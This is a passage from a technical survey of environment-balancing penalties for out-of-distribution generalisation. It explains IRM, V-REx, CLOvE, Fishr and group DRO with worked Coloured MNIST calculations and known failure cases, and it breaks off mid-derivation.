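# Environment-balancing penalties for out-of-distribution generalisation, from domain shift to class-level shift

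## Training environments and kinds of shift

An environment-balancing penalty is a term in a machine-learning model's training loss that grows when the model behaves differently on different subsets of the training data. Researchers add it in the hope that a model that behaves alike across those subsets will also work on data unlike any of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how models fail on such data with a thought experiment in which an image classifier learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture, and most of the camel photographs show desert. The classifier reaches a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, so it fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

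Real systems fail in the same way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The paper also tested a classifier on photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. After training on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, the classifier mislabelled 19% of further photographs from those locations and 41% from nine others. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping the photographs to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at the new locations.

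Each camera location here is an environment, meaning a subset of the data drawn under one set of conditions. A hospital or a country could also be an environment. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores environments: it pools all the data and looks for the model with the lowest average loss. Most of a neural network's layers compute a representation, meaning the features that a final classifier or a measure of distance uses. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes elsewhere, as with green backgrounds and cows. It is invariant if that relation is the same in every environment under consideration, as one hopes is true of a cow's shape.

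Two environments can be enough to expose a spurious feature. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. In the pooled data, green is a strong predictor of "cow", but keeping the two sets separate shows that the strength of the link varies. For this reason, Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling data before training, which destroys the information about what varies between sources.

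They also give a numerical example using a small linear model. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, with some noise, and Y in turn produces a by-product X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y, written σ², is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on X₁ and X₂ together puts a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, or 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, and very little weight on X₁. ERM therefore relies mainly on X₂. This gives better predictions while new data resemble the training data, but very large errors in an environment where something fixes X₂ at a million. The only sign of this problem in the training data is the change in the coefficient from 0.91 to 0.95, which pooling the data hides.

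*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) explains that no method does better than ERM in the long run if future environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, only average performance matters, and nothing else is known about the data. With unlimited data, even the cow classifier would classify correctly, because shape predicts the label perfectly and background does not. Problems arise with limited data and with models that have more parameters than training examples.

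### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution of the inputs X and the label Y factors as P(Y)P(X|Y) or as P(X)P(Y|X). Any of these four distributions can change between training and use.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for any given image stays the same.

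Label shift is a change in the label frequencies, P(Y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained on data collected up to August, in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on a chest X-ray as before, so P(X|Y) has not changed, but many more patients have it.

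Label shift also changes P(Y|X), even though P(X|Y) stays fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of pneumonia patients cough and 5% of everyone else does. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has pneumonia about 1% of the time. At a prevalence of 5%, the figure is about 39%. A model that learned the probabilities at the lower prevalence would be badly wrong at the higher one, although the disease causes coughs just as often. Defining a kind of shift therefore requires stating what stays fixed as well as what changes.

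The cow on the beach is an example of conditional shift, a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs given the label. Cows may be as common as before, but pictures of them look different. Environment-balancing methods usually assume this kind of shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the inputs. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) uses the example of predicting which American households receive food stamps. Eligibility rules differ between states, so two households with the same recorded attributes can have different outcomes if they live in different states.

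Real data seldom shift in only one of these ways. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to hidden variables. If an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the label, a change in its distribution can change all four quantities at once. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in P(X) predominate in computer vision, where human labels are consistent from image to image, while shifts in P(Y|X) predominate in tabular data, where relevant variables are often missing. The penalties rely on some invariant relation among the recorded features, so they may not help when the variable that would make the relation stable is missing.

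Researchers can deliberately produce each shift separately. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) do so in *TAFFY*, starting from artificial tables, to train a model for tabular data. Sampling rows by label changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). Sampling them by feature values changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), and doing so separately within each label changes P(X|Y) but not P(Y). The results are synthetic environments, a term for any environment made by sampling, splitting, reweighting or rewriting the data rather than observed as such.

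### New classes from a different population

In all of these cases the set of classes stays the same, but in face verification it can change. A verification system decides whether two images show the same person, and each person is a class. If the system is installed at the door of an office building, it encounters new classes when people arrive whom it never saw in training. If the neighbourhood changes, the newcomers may also differ in kind from the people in the training set.

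Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, describe this situation with an attribute A that every class possesses, such as hair colour. For an attribute with a few possible values a, the training classes c come from the distribution P and the later ones from Q:

P(c) = Σₐ P(c|a) P(a)  and  Q(c) = Σₐ P(c|a) Q(a)

Only the weights on the attribute differ. In their example, 80% of people are blond in training and 10% at test time. Photographs of any given person look the same in both, and so do blond people as a group. This is a class-level shift because the population that supplies the classes changes.

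This resembles label shift, but the remedy for label shift does not work here. Lipton and colleagues correct a classifier by weighting each training example by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one. Their method requires every class in the test data to appear in the training data. A person absent from the training set has an old frequency of zero, so the ratio is undefined. One could reweight by hair colour instead, but only by knowing in advance that hair colour would shift, and Slavutsky and Benjamini assume that nobody knows this.

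Class-level shift can be connected to the older methods by treating a pair of images as the input and "same person" or "different people" as the label. These two labels stay fixed, but the make-up of the pairs changes. If 80% of people in training are blond, both members of a randomly chosen pair of different people are dark-haired about 4% of the time. If only 10% are blond at test time, this rises to 81%. A model that rarely had to tell dark-haired people apart in training now has to do so for most pairs of different people. Class-level shift thus becomes a shift in P(X|Y), the kind that environment-balancing penalties were meant for.

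### The penalised objective

These penalties share a general form. For a model with parameters θ, training minimises

Σₑ ℓₑ(θ) + λ R(θ)

where ℓₑ is the loss in environment e, the sum runs over all training environments, and R is a balancing term that grows as the model's behaviour in the environments diverges. The methods differ mainly in what R measures. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks at whether one classifier is best everywhere, variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) at the variance of the losses, and calibration loss over environments (CLOvE) at how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

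λ sets how much predictive power to give up for balance. When λ is zero, the objective is ERM. Suppose there are two environments and R is the variance of the losses. One model has losses of 0.2 and 0.4, which sum to 0.6 with a variance of 0.01. Another has a loss of 0.35 in both, which sums to 0.7 with no variance. The second model has the lower objective once λ exceeds 10. It does better than the first in the hard environment and worse in the easy one. With a large enough λ, it would have the lower objective even if it did no better in the hard one. At the extreme, a model that ignores its inputs can be perfectly invariant, but Arjovsky and colleagues note that such a predictor has little power. Balance is useful only together with accuracy, and the formula does not guarantee that balance across the training environments extends to a new one.

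### Invariant causal prediction

The idea that stability across environments is informative comes from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the fact that the distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that does not act on the outcome itself. Their environments are experimental settings, such as a set of measurements taken without intervention and a set taken after interventions of some unknown kind.

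The method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the candidate variables to see whether its relation to the outcome is the same in all environments. In the linear case, this means the same regression coefficients and the same spread of errors. The method then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. In gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene varied more after interventions than before, so the empty subset failed. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for a second gene's activity, so the subset containing only that second gene passed. If the test is valid at level α, the final set contains no false cause with probability at least 1 − α.

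The guarantee is cautious, so the method often identifies few causes. With a single environment, even the empty subset passes, and the method identifies none. More environments, and more diverse ones, can only enlarge the set of causes it identifies. Peters and colleagues also considered splitting a single observational dataset into artificial blocks and using those as environments. The guarantee still holds if the splitting variable is not an effect of the outcome, for instance because it precedes the outcome in time. Splitting patients by the treatment they later received would break this condition, since treatment depends on the diagnosis. They left open whether blocks that meet the condition differ enough to identify any causes.

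Invariant causal prediction does not scale to images. The number of subsets of variables to test doubles with each added variable, and a single pixel is not a plausible cause of an image's label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning invariant features by adding a penalty to a neural network's loss, instead of selecting them from a list of variables.

### Worst groups and ranked pairs

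Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the main alternative that uses the same kind of information, trains the model to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss. The corresponding score is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that place waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Group DRO, with training stopped early to prevent overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% and lowered the average to 93.2%. The method requires a group label for every training example. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that minimising the worst training loss amounts to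 minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses, so in their linear example group DRO would still rely on X₂.

Verification needs a score other than accuracy, because accuracy depends on the distance threshold below which two images count as the same person. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For distances, this is the probability that a random same-person pair is closer together than a random different-person pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

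Reddy and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary training (ERM), with careful model selection, was competitive with specialised methods, even under the shifts that the penalties were designed for. It is therefore uncertain whether environment-balancing penalties work for class-level shift, where the classes are new. A further question is whether researchers can construct the environments when they do not know which variable will shift.

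## Coloured digits: how the penalties work

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST, a small artificial dataset, to test invariant risk minimisation. Colour is the best predictor of the label in the training data, but it is spurious, and a model does well at test only by ignoring it. The researchers started with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a random 25% of the labels. Using the labels that resulted, they coloured images with label 1 red and images with label 0 green, but gave the opposite colour to 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

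The shape of the digit therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time at test. A rule based on colour alone is right for 85% of the pooled training images, and no combination of colour and shape does better. Without the label noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, so ERM could minimise its training error by using shape.

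In the 2019 experiments, small neural networks trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. The training figure is above 85%, so the networks must also have memorised some images. Networks trained with the IRM penalty reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. Networks trained by ERM on greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the 75% ceiling for any rule based on shape.

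*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) uses a reduced version of the task, taken from earlier work by Kamath and colleagues, that makes the penalties easy to calculate by hand. It replaces each image with two numbers, D for the digit group and C for the colour. Both are −1 or +1, as is the label Y. If a feature differs from the label in a fraction p of cases, the least-squares coefficient for predicting the label from that feature is 1 − 2p. For colour, this is 0.8 in the 10% environment and 0.6 in the 20% environment, while for the digit it is 0.5 in both. At test the best coefficient on colour is −0.8, so a model that learned a positive colour coefficient is wrong most of the time.

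### IRM: one classifier for every environment

IRM treats a model as a representation Φ followed by a classifier w, and poses a problem with two levels:

minimise Σₑ ℓₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

w∘Φ means the classifier w applied to the representation Φ. If Φ keeps only colour, the best classifier multiplies it by 0.8 in one environment and by 0.6 in the other, so no single w satisfies the condition. A representation with both features doesn't satisfy it either, because the best weight on colour still differs between environments. If Φ keeps only the digit, w = 0.5 is best in both. An empty representation also satisfies the condition, but it has a higher loss, so the outer minimisation selects the digit.

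For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the condition means that among examples with the same value of Φ, the average label must be the same in every environment. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) expresses this as conditional independence, meaning that once Φ(X) is known, the environment carries no further information about the label.

Solving this problem directly takes a lot of computation, since testing each candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that measures how far w is from the best classifier. The squared distance between the two is the obvious choice, but it can lead gradient descent away from the solution. Suppose the representation contains colour multiplied by a number c. As c shrinks towards 0, the best classifier's weight on colour grows like 1/c, so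 the distance grows without limit. It drops suddenly at the solution, c = 0, where the representation no longer contains colour.

They avoid the division. With squared error, the best linear classifier w satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. The squared difference between the two sides is zero exactly when w is best, and it changes smoothly as c goes to zero.

One loophole remains. Multiplying Φ by a small number and dividing w by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty. Fixing w closes it. For linear models, they prove that w can simply be the number 1, with Φ producing the whole prediction. The difference between the two sides of the normal equations is, up to a factor of two, the derivative of the squared error with respect to w. The same derivative exists for other losses, which gives the practical form, IRMv1:

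Σₑ [ℓₑ(Φ) + λ (dℓₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The number w never changes during training. The derivative measures whether scaling all the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. For a colour predictor c·C, with aₑ as the best coefficient in environment e, the squared error is 1 − 2wcaₑ + w²c², and its derivative at w = 1 is 2c(c − aₑ). ERM on the pooled data gives c = 0.7. The derivative is then −0.14 in the 10% environment, where larger outputs would lower the loss, and +0.14 in the 20% environment, where smaller ones would. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ERM doesn't change c any further, but their squares add up to 0.039.

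The colour predictor's losses in the two environments are 0.37 and 0.65, or 1.02 in total. The digit predictor 0.5·D has a loss of 0.75 in each, or 1.5 in total. Because it has no penalty, its objective is lower than the colour predictor's once λ exceeds about 12.

A model could also mix the features and predict uD + vC. The derivative is then zero when u² + v² + uvaₑ = 0.5u + vaₑ. Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for the other leaves v(u − 1) = 0, so either v = 0 or u = 1. Setting u = 1 would require v² = −0.5, which is impossible, so only predictors that ignore colour have zero penalty in both environments. This result depends on the amount of label noise. With much less noise, a mixed solution exists, which is one source of the failures in the next section.

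In training, each derivative comes from a small batch of examples, so it is noisy, and squaring it overestimates the square of the true value on average. The implementation therefore multiplies the derivatives from two separate batches instead of squaring one.

The theory behind IRM does not cover its result on this dataset. The guarantee that invariance in training extends to new environments applies to linear models, and it requires more environments as the number of parameters grows. Arjovsky and colleagues had no such guarantee for neural networks, although two environments were enough here. Their trained network was also only approximately invariant, since the relation between its output and the label still differed across environments for extreme outputs, where there were few examples.

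The relationship between colour and label must also differ between environments. Two random subsets of one large dataset follow the same distribution, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. If the two coloured training sets were shuffled together and split at random, colour would disagree with the label in about 15% of cases in both halves. The best coefficient for colour would then be 0.7 in both, and the penalty would not favour the digit over colour.

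*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) solves the two-level problem another way, by giving each environment its own classifier and predicting with the average of them all. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the averaged predictor's loss in its own environment. If changing any one classifier alone cannot reduce the loss in its environment, the average is an invariant predictor. The proof also covers many nonlinear classifiers, which IRMv1 excludes by fixing w to a single number. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited. He points to the difficulty of the optimisation and to how little information a single label carries about the rule that produced it.

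### V-REx: equal losses

Variance risk extrapolation requires only one number from each environment, its loss. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and compared it mainly with IRM. With ℓ̄ for the mean of the losses over m environments, the objective is

ℓ̄ + λ · (1/m) Σₑ (ℓₑ − ℓ̄)²

If the loss is the error rate, predicting from colour gives losses of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two environments, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. Predicting from the digit gives a loss of 0.25 in both, with zero variance. Predicting from the digit has the lower objective when 0.15 + 0.0025λ is greater than 0.25, or when λ exceeds 40. Krueger and colleagues add the losses instead of averaging them, which doubles the threshold to 80.

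Because networks train on cross-entropy rather than error rates, a model that relies on colour can partly avoid the penalty by being less confident, which brings its losses in the two environments closer together. If its confidence is set to the best level for each λ, relying on the digit gives a lower penalised loss only once λ reaches about 45.

The gradient shows how the penalty acts during training. The deviations ℓₑ − ℓ̄ add up to zero, so the terms that contain the gradient of ℓ̄ cancel, and what remains is

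(1/m) Σₑ [1 + 2λ(ℓₑ − ℓ̄)] ∇ℓₑ

This is the ERM gradient with a new weight for each environment. An environment with an above-average loss gets a weight above 1, and one with a below-average loss gets a weight below 1. For the colour rule, the weight on the 10% environment is 1 − 0.1λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 10. At λ = 40 the weights are −3 and 5. When the weight is negative, gradient descent raises the loss in that environment, which is the one where colour best predicts the label. For a rule based on the digit, the losses are equal, so both weights are 1 and training proceeds as in ordinary ERM.

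Unlike group DRO, V-REx can give a training environment a negative weight. Group DRO minimises the worst training loss, which is 0.20 for colour and 0.25 for the digit, so it chooses colour. Without negative weights, a mixture of the two training environments contains at most 20% miscoloured images. The test environment, with 90%, equals eight times the 20% environment minus seven times the 10% environment. Krueger and colleagues call going beyond mixtures in this way extrapolation. They present V-REx as a simpler variant of minimax REx, which minimises the worst loss over such combinations and limits how negative the weights can be. Weights of −0.5 on the 10% environment and 1.5 on the 20% environment are enough to raise colour's error to 0.25, the same as the digit's.

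In their experiments, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and minimax REx 66.1%, against 22.3% for group DRO. They state that some of these results came from tuning on the test set, so small differences between the penalties mean little, but the gap to group DRO is far too large for the tuning to matter.

V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also differed between environments. Krueger and colleagues made three variants that changed the balance of classes, of particular digits, or of shades of red and green. They tried 340 random training settings for each degree of imbalance. At some strong imbalances, no setting brought IRM above chance at test. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of settings for the class variant, 23.7% for the digit variant and 2.0% for the colour variant, so it was still unreliable.

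Timing was critical for both penalties. A strong penalty from the start drives the network towards a constant output. If the penalty comes too late, the network has already memorised its training images, so its losses, their variance and the IRMv1 derivatives are all close to zero. Training by ERM for long enough made both penalties small even though neither was part of the objective, so a small penalty on training data does not prove that a network ignores colour. The best results came from increasing the penalty after roughly 100 passes through the data, when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to widen. Krueger and colleagues suggest using this gap to decide when to increase the penalty, but they had tested this only on Coloured MNIST.

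They also prove that equal losses can identify causes. In a linear model, suppose the environments include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different value. If a predictor gives an input more or less weight than the causal model does, equal losses require the fixed value to satisfy a quadratic equation. That equation has at most two solutions, so the predictor cannot have equal losses under all three interventions. The proof assumes that the noise in the outcome is the same in every environment. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, still considered the reasons for V-REx's success poorly understood, and proposed a slightly different variance penalty with a rule for choosing its weight.

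### CLOvE: calibration in every environment

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Wald and colleagues give the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 90% probability of being ill. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may rely on something specific to each hospital. Similarly, a model that relies on the colour of the digits is calibrated on the pooled data if its confidence is 0.85, but its accuracy is 0.90 in one environment and 0.80 in the other. A model that relies on the digit itself can be calibrated in both environments with a confidence of 0.75, because its accuracy is 0.75 in each.

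Calibration in every environment is closely tied to the invariance that IRM seeks. If a model is calibrated everywhere, 75% of the examples given an output of 0.75 have positive labels in each environment, so the relation between output and label is invariant. Conversely, if this relation is invariant but the probabilities are wrong, a single correction that replaces each output with the observed frequency of positive labels calibrates the model in every environment. The correction does not increase squared error, because this frequency is the mean label for that output, and the mean minimises squared error.

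The usual measure of miscalibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with confidence in each bin. It is awkward to train on, because it jumps when a prediction crosses from one bin to the next. CLOvE uses a smooth measure that Kumar and colleagues had developed for a single dataset. For m examples it is

r = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − fᵢ)(cⱼ − fⱼ) k(fᵢ, fⱼ)

where fᵢ is the model's confidence on example i, and cᵢ is 1 if its prediction is correct and 0 if not. The function k is a kernel, a measure of similarity. Here it is exp(−2.5(fᵢ − fⱼ)²), which equals 1 for two predictions with the same confidence and falls as they move apart. If the model is overconfident around some level, the differences cᵢ − fᵢ there are negative on average, their products are positive on average, and r grows. If the model is calibrated, the differences cancel. CLOvE computes r separately for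 each environment and adds the results.

For the colour model, every confidence is 0.85, so k is always 1 and r is the squared gap between accuracy and confidence, which is 0.05² = 0.0025 in each environment. For the digit model, r is zero in both environments. A model that always outputs 0.5 also has zero penalty, since the two labels are equally common.

CLOvE is stricter than IRMv1. The IRMv1 derivative is a single number per environment, in which errors at different confidence levels can cancel, whereas CLOvE reaches zero only if the model is calibrated at every level. Wald and colleagues show that CLOvE excludes colour in some versions of the reduced task where IRMv1 does not. They also prove that, for linear classifiers and normally distributed features, calibration removes all weight from spurious features if it holds in more than twice as many environments as there are spurious features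 and those environments are sufficiently varied. On the original Coloured MNIST, both penalties produced some nearly invariant networks. IRMv1 produced more, though Wald and colleagues had not tuned the range of settings to suit CLOvE.

Calibration was more useful for choosing between trained networks. Wald and colleagues selected from a pool of networks trained with ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE. The network with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments scored 85.4% on that data and 11.0% at test. They then picked the network with the lowest average calibration error among those above a minimum accuracy. With the minimum set below 75%, the chosen network reached 65.0% at test, but with a minimum above 75%, test accuracy fell sharply. The method therefore requires a decision about how much training accuracy to give up, and on real data the right threshold is unknown.

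### Fishr: equal gradient variances

*Fishr* (2021) penalises differences between environments in the variance of the gradients of individual examples. An example's gradient determines how much that example alone would change the classifier's weights. For the predictor c·C with squared error, the gradient is 2(c − CY), where CY is +1 if colour and label agree and −1 if they do not. Its mean is 2(c − aₑ), and multiplying this by c gives the IRMv1 derivative. Its variance is 4(1 − aₑ²), or 1.44 in the 10% environment and 2.56 in the 20% environment. For a predictor that uses the digit instead, the variance is 3 in both. In general, the gradient for a weight is the prediction error multiplied by the value of the feature, so its variance resembles a squared error that counts examples more when that feature is large. This is why *Fishr* describes the method as a version of V-REx that adapts to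 each feature.

### Equal losses and equal classifiers

The four penalties compare different quantities, but on the coloured digits they all favour the same feature.

| Penalty | Quantity compared across environments | Colour | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Best coefficient | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| V-REx | Loss (here, error rate) | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| CLOvE | Accuracy at a given confidence | 0.90 and 0.80 at 0.85 | 0.75 and 0.75 at 0.75 |
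| Fishr | Variance of gradients | 1.44 and 2.56 | 3 and 3 |

The four penalties agree because every entry depends on one number, the rate p at which the feature disagrees with the label, so all four quantities vary when p does. Coloured MNIST can therefore show that a penalty works, but not which quantity to equalise. The agreement also depends on the label noise being 25% in both environments. If it were 20% in one and 30% in the other, the digit's error would vary exactly as much as colour's, and its best coefficient would be 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. None of the four penalties would then favour the digit over colour.

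The linear example of the previous section, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows how the two conditions differ. X₁ meets IRM's condition because its best coefficient is the same in both environments, but its squared errors are 10 and 20 because Y is noisier in one environment. Predicting Y = X₂ gives a squared error of 1 in both, which is the variance of the noise in X₂. V-REx therefore favours X₂, whose losses are both equal and lower. X₂ does not meet IRM's condition, since the best coefficient on X₂ alone is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. If an intervention sets X₂ to a million, V-REx's predictor fails, but IRM's still works because it does not use X₂.

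Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in larger linear models whose noise in Y varied between environments. In one setup, the mean squared error in the weights on non-causal variables was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. They tried subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's loss, but this did not solve the problem. In the example above, this subtraction would change the losses for X₁ from 10 and 20 to −10 and −20, which are still unequal. They would need to subtract only the variance of the noise, which is unknown until the causal model is found.

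Requiring equal loss thus rules out a good feature when one environment is harder than the others, yet admits a spurious feature whose errors happen to match across environments. Requiring the same best classifier in every environment allows for differences in difficulty, but it does not help when a model of limited capacity performs poorly on a kind of input that is rare in training, which V-REx can correct. The better choice depends on why the losses differ, which cannot be determined from the losses alone.

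In face verification, some groups of people are harder to tell apart than others, so V-REx's penalty on unequal losses could reflect difficulty that no model can remove. V-REx is still the easiest of the four to adapt, because it needs only one score per environment. Slavutsky and Benjamini later replaced the loss with AUC to get the VarAUC penalty. CLOvE needs a probability for each pair of images, so a system that outputs distances must first convert them to probabilities.

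## Small models in which the penalties fail

The penalties' success on the coloured digits depended on details of that dataset. Several groups have investigated what this success depends on by studying models with only a few features, where one can calculate the best predictor exactly.

### What invariance assumes

The penalties work only if some feature predicts the label well and has the same relation to it in every environment. In the food-stamp example, the only invariant predictor may be a constant. V-REx also requires equal label noise in every environment, a condition that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls domain homoskedasticity.

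The relation between spurious features and the label must vary across the training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text, builds its training environments to differ in this way. A three-colour dataset in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily this condition can fail. Most images with label 1 are green in one training environment and blue in the other, while most images with label 0 are red in both. The relation of green and blue to the label therefore varies, but the rule "red means 0, anything else means 1" works equally well in both environments. If each main colour covers 90% of the images with its label, the other two colours split the rest evenly, and the two labels are equally common, the rule is right for 92.5% of images in both environments, with the same error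 rates for each label. It meets IRM's invariance requirement exactly and is more accurate than the shape of the digit, which is right 75% of the time. In the test environment, most images with label 1 are red, and the rule is right only 20% of the time.

The environment must also affect the label only through the features. In the original version of this dataset, 90% of images in one training environment have label 1, compared with 10% in the other. A network that identifies an image's environment can therefore predict its label with 90% accuracy. IRM compares examples from different environments that have the same representation, but if the representation encodes the environment, there are no such examples. When colour and label were strongly linked, IRM's test accuracy fell sharply and balancing the labels did not help, and the calculation with red images suggests why.

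Guo and colleagues treat shape as invariant in this dataset, but the unequal label frequencies also change the relationship between shape and label. If the environments come from sampling images by label, a shape that indicates label 1 appears with that label 96% of the time in one environment and 25% of the time in the other. They improved the results by adding a term that makes the representations of images with the same label overlap across environments.

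Finally, there must be enough environments. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that IRM's condition reduces to ordinary training when there is only one. The number needed depends on how many features vary.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered this for a model with normally distributed features. The label y is +1 or −1, with fixed probabilities. Given the label, two groups of features follow

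z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I)  and  z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

The invariant features z_c have the same mean μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment, while the mean and variance of the environmental features z_e depend on the environment. The learner receives some function of z_c and z_e that loses no information, and has unlimited data from each environment.

The best linear weights on such features are twice the mean divided by the variance. These weights are the same in every environment for z_c but differ between environments for z_e, so IRM ought to drop z_e. It may not, because a combination of environmental features can have a stable weight even if no single one does.

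Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features, each with variance 1. The features' means for label +1 are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Their best weights are 4 and 2 in the first, and 2 and 4 in the second. However, the sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both. If the labels are equally common, a classifier that uses only this sum has an error of 1.7% in each environment, while one that uses a single invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 has an error of 15.9%. Both classifiers satisfy IRM's condition, and IRM selects the one with the lower loss, which is the one based on the sum. The V-REx penalty on this classifier is also zero, because its loss is the same in both environments. In a new environment where the means are −2 and −1, its error is 98.3%.

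A third training environment with means of 3 and 1 would solve the problem, because the sum would have a mean of 4 in that environment, and no other combination of the two features has the same weight in all three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule for inputs that are a linear function of the features. If there are more environments than environmental features, then under mild conditions every informative solution to the IRM problem uses only invariant features. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the environments' means are linearly independent, the solution with the lowest loss always uses environmental features. With 100 environmental features and five hospitals, the stable combinations can span 96 dimensions.

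Arjovsky and colleagues had shown only that a certain number of environments is sufficient, and that number grows with the dimension of the input, which for an image is the number of pixels. The new threshold is lower, but Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that it is necessary, and they expect real data to have far more environmental features than environments. Only environments that differ count towards the threshold, so researchers cannot reach it by splitting one dataset at random.

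### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses different features in different regions. Suppose there are 100 environmental features, each with variance 1, so that points from one environment with one label lie about 10 units from their mean. They place a ball of radius 14 around the mean for each training environment and label. The representation contains only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the predictor is the same as the one ERM would learn.

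Fewer than four training points in a million fall outside the balls. The predictor therefore ignores the environmental features on almost all the training data, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a new environment whose means lie 30 units from all the training means, points are typically about 32 units from the training means. This puts them outside every ball, so the predictor acts like ERM on nearly all of them. If the environmental features are strong enough and their relation to the label reverses, the error can exceed 97%.

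The number of training examples needed to detect the difference grows exponentially with the number of environmental features. Training environments that covered the whole range of conditions would rule out the predictor, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM or group DRO would then do just as well. They extend these results to V-REx and similar penalties.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. On the coloured digits, networks trained with only two environments learned to rely mostly on the digit's shape. Still, a low penalty is no evidence that a predictor will work on data far from the training environments. Any confidence that it will must rest on something else, such as the kind of function that networks tend to learn.

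### Two bits: a failure of IRMv1

Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result applies to exact solutions of IRM's original two-level problem. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found a separate failure that comes from IRMv1, the practical form of IRM. They used the reduced version of the coloured digits, with only the digit group D and the colour C as inputs.

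Suppose the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases everywhere, and the colour in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The best coefficient for the digit alone is d = 0.8, and for colour alone aₑ is 0.6 and 0.5. For the predictor uD + vC with squared error, the IRMv1 derivative is zero when

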